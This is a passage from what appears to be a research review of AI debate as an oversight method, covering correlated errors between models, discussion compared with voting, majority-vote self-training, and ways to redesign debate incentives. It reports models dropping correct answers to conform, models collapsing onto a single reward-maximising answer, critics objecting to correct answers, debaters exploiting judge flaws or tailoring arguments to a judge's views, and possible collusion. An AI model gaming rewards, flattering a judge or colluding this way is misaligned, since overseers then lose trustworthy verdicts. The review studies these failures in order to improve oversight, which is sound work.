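If the correlation between voters is 0.1, a thousand of them provide about as much evidence as ten independent voters. In the example the correlation is 0.56, so any number of copies provides less evidence than two independent voters.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate between attempts at rough numerical estimates. The correlation was about 0.91 for two attempts by the same model and 0.59 for two different models. Subtracting the average for each question and run left the same-model errors almost uncorrelated, which means that the attempts varied almost independently around the same wrong estimate.

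### How often different models make the same mistakes

If a question has several wrong answers, two debaters can both be wrong and still disagree. Agreement is then stronger evidence that they are right, unless they tend to choose the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that they do. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. (The 60% in the earlier example is a different quantity, the chance that one debater is wrong when the other is.)

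Suppose the debaters are both wrong on 12% of questions, as in the middle row of the table, and each question has three wrong options. If they choose among these at random, an agreed answer is right 95% of the time. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of those questions, an agreed answer is right 91% of the time.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. They also found that, even after accounting for these similarities, more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes.

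Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. The researchers don't know why, although differences in question difficulty seemed to explain little of the increase.

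Studies from 2026 also found shared errors in other kinds of task:

- On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98%.
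- In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the mistakes of students in tutoring conversations. Their agreement beyond chance was about 0.77 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the labels that human raters had settled on. The two human raters had initially agreed with each other at only about 0.59, however, so some of the gap may come from errors in the human labels.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, more than the 2.3% predicted by a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it depends on so few problems. But if every model gets a problem wrong, a vote or discussion that ends by choosing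 one of their answers must also get it wrong.

Shared errors also affect the judge. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, the graders overrated those less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. Goel and colleagues found that nine AI judges all gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. If two debaters and their judge share a misconception, their agreement on it is no more evidence than one model's answer.

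### When copies discuss a question

The models discussed so far answered separately. In what many researchers call multi-agent debate, several copies read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then vote. This is a cooperative discussion, with no judge and no reward for winning.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of discussion from that of voting. They gave five copies of a model questions from seven test sets, on subjects such as arithmetic, medicine and common sense. In the version shown here, every copy read all the others' answers.

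| Method | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five copies vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of discussion | 70.5% | 67.6% |

On average, voting alone beat discussion followed by voting, and longer discussions did worse.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy keeps a tally for every possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the tally, then adds one point for each answer it reads. Suppose a copy has ten points, six of them for the right answer, and reads five answers that are each right 60% of the time. On average three of the five are right, so the expected share for the right answer becomes

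(6 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5) = 60%

which is what it was before. In a particular discussion the share could fall to 40% or rise to 73%, but neither direction is favoured. A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that a copy's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever the copies it listens to have, on average, the same belief as its own. The average accuracy of the individual copies in their experiments stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

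The theorem assumes that a copy counts the answers it reads without judging the arguments for them. Liu and colleagues, who trained a model on its own disagreements, extended the theory to include such judgement. Suppose the copy in the example also adds five points after judging the arguments, and on average four of them go to the right answer. The right answer's expected share is then (6 + 3 + 4) ÷ (10 + 5 + 5) = 65%. In the next round, the same quality of judgement raises that share by only about three more percentage points, because the tally is larger. Meanwhile, the copies' answers become more alike because they have read the same material, so voting among them helps less. This could explain why discussion often helps early on and then stops.

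*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which discussion beats a majority vote. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a model gains from reading another's answer.

### Giving up correct answers

Discussion can also lower accuracy. On the arithmetic questions, a single Qwen copy was right 81% of the time and a vote among five copies was right 99% of the time. After five rounds of discussion, the vote was right only 67% of the time. Under the tally model, discussion could have cancelled the benefit of voting here but should not have pushed accuracy well below that of a single copy, so copies were evidently giving up correct answers.

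Models may agree because they conform to one another. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that a model was most likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one when no other model had agreed with it. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025), models that more often abandoned correct answers during a disagreement also scored higher on a measure of superficial agreement (correlation 0.90). Doubting an answer that no other model shares is often sensible, but it does harm when the others share an error.

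Models sometimes change their answers for reasons other than conformity, though. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers to difficult multiple-choice questions. The model changed 37% of them with no information about other answers, 47% when it saw which answers others had chosen, and 51% when it also saw their reasoning. Most of the changes would therefore have happened without any discussion. Seeing others' answers added ten percentage points and seeing their reasoning added only four more, which suggests that the model responded more to the answers than to the reasoning.

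Discussion helped in some tests. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, discussion reached 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for voting. They also tried an artificial rule that prevented copies from changing a correct answer. With this rule, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary discussion. The rule requires the answer key, but the improvement shows that copies had often given correct answers during discussion and then abandoned them.

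Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *When Debate Helps* that discussion can beat voting only if someone proposes the correct answer and the group recognises it even though the majority is wrong. Accuracy improved when they chose groups whose members tended to solve different questions. Discussion also did better than applying the same final step directly to the initial proposals.

### When agreement is the reward

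Irving and colleagues warned that rewarding both debaters could lead them to collude. Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself show that something similar can happen without any plan to collude.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on test questions without using the correct answers. The model answered each question 64 times, and the most common answer served as the label. Answers that matched the label received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. A Qwen mathematics model with seven billion parameters improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on a 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a broader set of mathematics problems. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

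This success is surprising, because on any single question the reward strengthens whichever answer is already most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In a majority vote among 64 attempts, the wrong answer wins about 93% of the time, so training makes it more common. Once all 64 attempts agree, they all earn a reward of 1 and the question no longer provides any signal.

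Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why training on majority-vote labels can raise accuracy even when some of the labels are wrong. One update combines many questions and changes parameters that they all share, so a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch of 256 questions, the majority was wrong on 76. The update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76, because what the model learned from correct labels on other questions carried over.

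The wrong labels do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, since they then largely cancel. If a random share ε of labels is reversed, the expected update is

(1 − 2ε) × the update from correct labels

The factor 1 − 2ε is also J, the measure used earlier, for a judge that reverses a share ε of its verdicts at random. If 30% of labels are reversed at random, the update is on average 40% as large but points in the same direction. When Wilson and colleagues instead reversed the same share by a rule based on response length, the update no longer pointed in the right direction. This suggests that a mistake repeated across many questions is a greater danger to majority voting than the number of wrong labels. Training on the answer key still ended ahead in their experiments.

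Longer training can make copies of a model agree on a wrong answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen model for matching the most common of its 32 answers to each question. When trained on two of the problem sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. When trained on a third, harder set, its accuracy on new problems rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

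A model that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible reward, because the rule rewards consistency. The model's agreement with itself jumped just as its accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen what looked like sudden success. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of questions with known answers to choose when. They also saw the model's outputs move sharply away from those of the starting model at the point of collapse, a warning sign that developers can detect without known answers.

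Other researchers saw similar failures. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one of the models tested, a small one specialised in mathematics, remained stable under prolonged training on majority answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes models whose reasoning stayed mostly orderly but whose final answers showed the same kind of consistent error. Their scores on other tasks barely changed, so tests on those tasks would not have revealed the problem.

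### When agreement is informative

Agreement is better evidence when it survives a challenge, such as new evidence against the answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. These unanimous answers were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard test sets, and 79% of the time on a set written to challenge experts. The researchers then retrieved evidence against each unanimous answer and asked again. On the three standard sets, the majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3% to 6% where it had been right. Merely telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers.

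The evidence therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but it failed to overturn most of the wrong ones. Suppose 15% of unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence overturns 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the right ones. About 13% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. The evidence is more useful for finding answers to check by hand, since nearly half of those it overturns would be wrong. For mathematics, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tool results as separate evidence, so a popular but false answer can lose its majority.

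Separate training helps too, if it leads to different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of separately trained models was unanimous and wrong on only about 2% of 198 science questions. Each of these errors came from a convention or rule of thumb that all the models had learned, such as reporting a chemical quantity per mole. But models from different companies don't always make independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared AI judges on one test set and found an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as between Google's own models. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and openly released ones. The open models were less accurate, so including one adds independence but loses some accuracy.

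In a competitive debate, agreement can also be informative because a debater gave up the chance to win by objecting. Suppose 80% of a proposer's answers are right, and a critic who is paid for successful objections can overturn half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. An answer that survives is then right with probability

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 88%

If the critic is a copy that shares most of the proposer's mistakes, it might overturn only a fifth of the wrong answers, and the chance that a surviving answer is right falls to 82%. If the critic can overturn half of the right answers as well as half of the wrong ones, survival is no evidence that an answer is right, and the chance is 80%. The chance is also 80% if the critic is rewarded as much for agreeing as for winning an objection, because the critic then has no reason to object.

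## Which changes to the game keep a matched contest informative?

An agreed answer is better evidence when a debater could have objected and would have gained by doing so. Designers can influence both the ability and the incentive to object by changing which side each debater argues, whom it faces, which questions it gets and how the judge scores the result. Some of these changes only make rewards vary again, while others also make rewards depend more on whether the answer is right. The second effect matters more because a model will learn from any consistent difference in reward, even one unrelated to correctness.

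### Assigned sides

If the experimenter assigns the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, the judge has to choose between them in every debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this setup in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Anthropic also used. As in Anthropic's experiment, only the debaters could read the story, and a program checked their quotations.

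| Judge | No help | One model arguing for an assigned answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This selection raised the AI judge's accuracy because it helped the debater with the correct answer more. When one model argued alone, the same selection lowered the judge's accuracy.

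Much of the benefit depended on the debaters having a story that the judge couldn't read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions. Debate always beat a single model arguing for an assigned answer, but that is a weak baseline because the model has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, and even then it didn't help the weakest judge. On questions about mathematics, science and logic, it gave weaker judges little or no benefit. A judge as capable as the debaters did worse after reading a debate.

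A debater may also argue one assigned side better than the other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, determined four models' views on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had the models debate both sides. All four were more persuasive when they defended the view they already held. If this also holds for factual questions, then when sides are assigned, the answer the model believes has an advantage, whether or not it is correct.

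The same study shows why letting models choose which side to defend is risky. When the researchers described a judge likely to disagree with a model's view, the model often defended the judge's side, which it seldom did without that description. Two debaters who both chose this way would agree on whatever they thought the judge already believed.

Assigning debaters opposite sides doesn't fully prevent agreement either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue from a general premise that fitted its claim. For example, a debater with a false claim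 about American policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed.

People judging these debates chose the true claim 41.3% of the time beforehand and 57.6% afterwards. Questioning a single model with an assigned side didn't help. Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% (a drop that could be due to chance), and Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

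The main drawback of assigned sides is that training no longer improves the opening answer. If correct answers win more often, debaters who chose their own answers could learn to choose correct ones. When the experimenter assigns the answers, the advantage of defending a correct one is only noise, which Arnesen and colleagues designed their training to remove.

Training also reinforces successful lies, because one debater always has to defend a false answer. Suppose the correct side wins 76% of debates and the trainer compares each side's results with that side's own average. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, a win for the correct side is 0.24 above its average, while a win for the false side is 0.76 above its average.

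One compromise is to let one debater choose its answer and give the other answer to its opponent. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues simulated this by selecting debates in which one side matched the model's own answer. When that answer was wrong, judges noticed the error much more often than they did without an opponent, though they also rejected more correct answers. A trainer could use this format to improve the first debater's choice of answer. But on the questions without a hidden text, the model chose correctly 84% of the time, so its opponent would have to defend the wrong answer just as often.

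### A critic that knows more than the judge

A critic can help only if it notices something that the judge would miss.

Elasky and colleagues measured this with a critic that was free to agree or disagree with the proposer. They first tested programming problems and visual logic puzzles. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added competition mathematics. The table shows macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers so that a judge can't score well by accepting every answer.

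| Task | Debater / judge | Judge sees only the answer | Proposer also defends it | Debate with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen 122B / 35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen 35B / 4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 122B / 35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
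| Mathematics | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen 35B / 4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight combinations as successes for debate because the judge did significantly better with a critic than with only the proposer's defence. For gpt-oss on mathematics, however, the judge did just as well with the answer alone, so the critic only made up for the harm done by one-sided persuasion.

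In the original five combinations, on code and logic, debate helped only when the critic classified answers more accurately than the judge did alone and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Both conditions held in three combinations and both failed in the other two, so the study can't show whether either would be enough by itself. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage wasn't enough to make debate help.

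A useful critic ties the reward more closely to the truth. J is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which equals twice its balanced accuracy minus 1. The reported gains in balanced accuracy over a judge that heard only the proposer's defence imply that J rose by 0.26 to 0.29 in the three successful combinations on code and logic, and by about 0.12 in the two on mathematics.

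Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful combinations on code and logic, removing them left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, so a trainer could use shorter debates. But Elasky and colleagues only measured how well the judge labelled answers. In the Gemini training experiment, a rebuttal by the proposer slowed judge hacking when the judge was weak.

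The judge may also follow the critic's mistakes. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap may arise because critics make more mistakes on harder questions. The critic's advantage may also disappear in training. The critic in this study had no reward to optimize, whereas the critics in the Qwen and Gemini training runs learned to object to correct answers.

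A commenter on the update argued that a critic without opposed incentives is only a "scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format was not adversarial and described the rewards they plan to use in training. When the two sides disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both receive nothing if they are right and a penalty if they are wrong.

Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A critic that would convince the judge with probability p then has an expected score of 2p − 1 from objecting, which is positive when p is above 0.5. Staying silent scores at most zero, so debaters aren't rewarded for agreeing. But on questions without known answers, someone still has to decide whether both debaters are wrong. If the judge decides and shares their mistake, the debaters aren't penalized.

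### A pool of opponents

Training against a varied pool of opponents can keep a player in practice against older strategies and expose weaknesses it shares with the current copy of itself.

DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is the best-known example. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a "league" with three kinds of player:

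- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play against themselves and against saved versions of past players, more often those that tend to beat them.
- Main exploiters play against the main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to beat every possible opponent themselves.

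An exploiter learns little if it loses every game, so when it rarely beats the current main agent, it plays against saved versions of that agent instead. Each version is weighted by x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of beating that version. This weight is also the variance of a win-or-lose reward, and it is largest at x = 1/2, so the exploiter mostly faces opponents of about its own strength. The table compares this rule with one that favours the hardest opponents, for a pool of three.

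| Chance of beating the opponent | Share of games if weighted by 1 − x | Share of games if weighted by x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 58% |
| 10% | 60% | 21% |

Training against past opponents barely raised AlphaStar's average strength, but it made the agent much harder for its own past versions to beat. In a simplified version of the training, Vinyals and colleagues measured an Elo rating of 1,519 for pure self-play and 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and past opponents. They also recorded each player's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. Averaged over training, this was 46% for pure self-play and 71% for the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating to 1,824.

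The full league required considerable resources. It trained 12 players at once, each on 32 specialised chips for 44 days, and saved almost 900 versions of them. It also relied on records of human games to give the players a variety of strategies. In the simplified training, the rating without any human data was only 149. The league probably still missed some weaknesses, since *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported exploiters that were much better at finding them.

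Irving and colleagues mention that training against a pool of past opponents might stop honest debaters from forgetting how to refute lies. They note that this isn't guaranteed to work, and that it isn't always necessary, since the first AlphaGo used a pool but later versions did not. A pool that included dishonest debaters would give honest ones regular practice at refutation.

In debate, however, an exploiter may win by taking advantage of the judge's flaws, and the main debaters may then learn the same tactic. A league would expose debaters to more arguments without making the verdicts more accurate.

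### Questions of the right difficulty

Copies of a model disagree more often on questions they sometimes get wrong. If a question has two possible answers and each copy is right half the time, two independent attempts will differ half the time. Choosing such questions in advance serves the same purpose as filtering out groups in which every attempt has the same result, but it avoids generating attempts only to discard them. Chess engine developers do something similar when they choose unbalanced openings.

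R-Zero, a self-play system introduced in 2025, trains one model to set questions and another to solve them. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) gives the question-setter's reward as

reward = 1 − 2 × |share of the solver's most common answer − ½|

If the solver's most common answer appears in four of eight attempts, the question-setter receives the full reward of 1. It receives 0.5 if the answer appears in six attempts and nothing if it appears in all eight. The two models train in turn, so the questions become harder as the solver improves. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a related system in which the solver's reward dropped sharply each time a new batch of questions arrived, so the solver always had something left to learn.

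R-Zero's weakness is that nobody supplies the correct answers, so it uses the solver's most common answer as the label. The question-setter's reward is highest when half of the solver's attempts give that answer, whether or not it is correct. Confusing or badly posed questions can therefore earn a high reward too.

These labels become less accurate as training goes on. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63%. In VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, estimated accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds as the question-setter improved. If R-Zero's wrong labels acted like random reversals, the useful part of the average update would fall from 58% to 26% of what it would be with perfect labels. The solver's repeated mistakes are not random, so the real damage could be greater. The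 rewards would still vary as much as the designers intended.

Later systems try to control this in different ways. *V-Zero* (2026) trains its solver only on questions where 30% to 80% of attempts agree. This excludes trivial questions and those with almost no agreement, but a popular wrong answer can still become the label. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the other two models, because a fixed judge may limit how far they can improve. But the judge learns from comparisons produced in the same self-play loop, so it could learn the loop's errors. Absolute Zero Reasoner, which *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) describes alongside R-Zero, runs code to check the answers. The program's result doesn't depend on how many attempts agree with it, so questions can become harder without the labels becoming less reliable.

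A judged debate is closer to R-Zero than to Absolute Zero Reasoner. Questions that divide the debaters will often be hard for a weaker judge too, so choosing them may lead to debates in which the debaters no longer agree but the judge is guessing.

### Scoring the debate differently

If debaters make their statements simultaneously, neither has the last word. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues found that an AI judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings when debaters took turns. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between turn-taking and simultaneous debates. Both findings can hold because, if the correct side speaks second half the time, a bias towards the second speaker helps it in some debates and hurts it in others. Average accuracy may then hardly change, but the bias still makes individual rewards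 noisier. Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous statements may also add noise or make the game harder to learn.

Repeating each debate with the order reversed also gives both debaters the same opportunities, but it doubles what the judge has to read.

Irving and colleagues also considered komi, the extra points that compensate the second player in Go. Suppose a judge scores four debates, and the second speaker wins them by 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 points. Win-or-lose rewards contain no signal here because they are the same in all four debates. If the first speaker starts with 0.3 points, the margins become 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, and each side wins twice. A trainer who used the margins as rewards would not need komi, because subtracting their average, 0.3, gives the same four numbers.

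Komi can do harm in a proposer-critic debate, where an even split is often the wrong result. If a proposer is right on 90 questions out of 100, a perfect judge would accept 90 answers. Adjusting the score until each side wins 50 debates would force the judge to reject at least 40 correct answers. Word limits, which helped keep the Gemini critic from dominating, don't impose any particular split. Komi is safer for correcting an advantage unrelated to the answer, such as speaking second.

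Graded verdicts can also discourage reckless arguments. Suppose a losing debater can make a modest reply that leaves it 0.2 points behind, or a wild claim that has a 20% chance of putting it 0.1 ahead and otherwise leaves it 0.6 behind. If only winning matters, the wild claim is better, because the modest reply always loses. If the reward is the margin, the modest reply is better, because it scores −0.2 while the wild claim averages −0.46. But the judge must then give meaningful scores, and AI judges often give both sides the same score.

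Another option is to reward debaters for admitting ignorance. Otherwise, two debaters facing a question too hard for them may agree on a guess. Irving and colleagues require the debater to justify its admission. Their example uses a board game and a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will take too long to decide, and she and Bob then play it out. Bob wins the debate if he wins the game within the limit. Otherwise, Alice has justified her claim.

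If both debaters admit ignorance, the user at least learns not to rely on an answer. But a judge that accepts claims of ignorance too easily would train debaters to make them every time. Designers would notice if this made debate useless, but they might miss the opposite problem, where a debater should admit ignorance and its opponent can't convince the judge of this.

### Checking the critic's objection

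Under the changes to scoring, the outcome still depends on the judge's opinion. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an outside checker to decide whether the critic's objection is valid. In its main example, one model writes a short biography and a critic picks out a fact that is likely to be wrong. An automated system then checks it against Wikipedia. If the fact is false, the critic receives 1 and the writer 0, and if it is true, the rewards are reversed. For programs, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail.

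The critic can't win by sounding confident, and the checker has to examine only the claims that the critic selects. Wu and colleagues compared this with checking every fact in eight-sentence biographies written by a Qwen model with eight billion parameters:

| Method | Share of facts that were correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.3% | none |
| Check every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
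| Check the facts chosen by the critic | 88.9% | 76,800 |

On programming, models trained this way scored about one point higher on average than models trained with a fixed set of tests, and they trained on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000.

The benefit depended on the checker. When the researchers trained a smaller model with random verdicts in place of the checker's, 60.7% of the model's facts were correct, slightly below the 61.9% for the untrained model. The rewards still varied, but they no longer depended on whether the facts were true.

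Wu and colleagues also tested a frozen critic. The writer soon learned to avoid its objections and passed about 81% of the checks, compared with about 60% against a critic that kept training. Treating these figures as win rates gives a reward variance of 0.15 with the frozen critic and 0.24 with the critic that kept training. With the frozen critic, the writer partly learned to say less. The smaller model's biographies contained fewer correct facts on average (17.8 against 21.6), although a slightly higher share of their facts was correct (82.5% against 81.7%).

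This supports training the critic when a checker can reject its false accusations. It doesn't settle whether to do so in ordinary debate, where the critic can also improve by misleading the judge.

An outside check works only for claims the checker can settle. If the critic overlooks an error, the writer still receives the full reward. The checker can also be wrong. Wu and colleagues used the same fact-checking system for training and evaluation, so a false statement that it consistently accepted would have counted as correct in both.

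The table compares these changes by whether they restore differences in reward and whether they connect those differences to the truth.

| Change | Do rewards vary again? | Do they depend more on the truth? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | Yes, if the debaters keep to them | Only if the judge favours correct answers | Rewards successful lies and stops training the opening answer |
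| Critic more able than the judge | Yes, when the critic objects | Yes, if the judge checks the objections | Judge may copy the critic's mistakes |
| Pool of opponents | Yes | No | Much more computation |
| Questions that divide the model | Yes | No, unless something else checks the answers | Labels or verdicts become less reliable |
| Simultaneous or repeated debates | Yes, if speaking order was deciding the result | Slightly, by removing one bias | Harder learning or twice the reading |
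| Komi | Yes | No | Can force a judge to reject correct answers |
| Graded verdicts | Yes, with fewer ties | Only if the scores reflect the truth | Needs a judge that gives meaningful scores |
| Credit for admitting ignorance | Sometimes | Partly, by replacing some guesses | Debaters may plead ignorance too often |
| Outside check of objections | Yes, while the critic finds errors | Yes, for claims the checker can settle | Needs a reliable checker |
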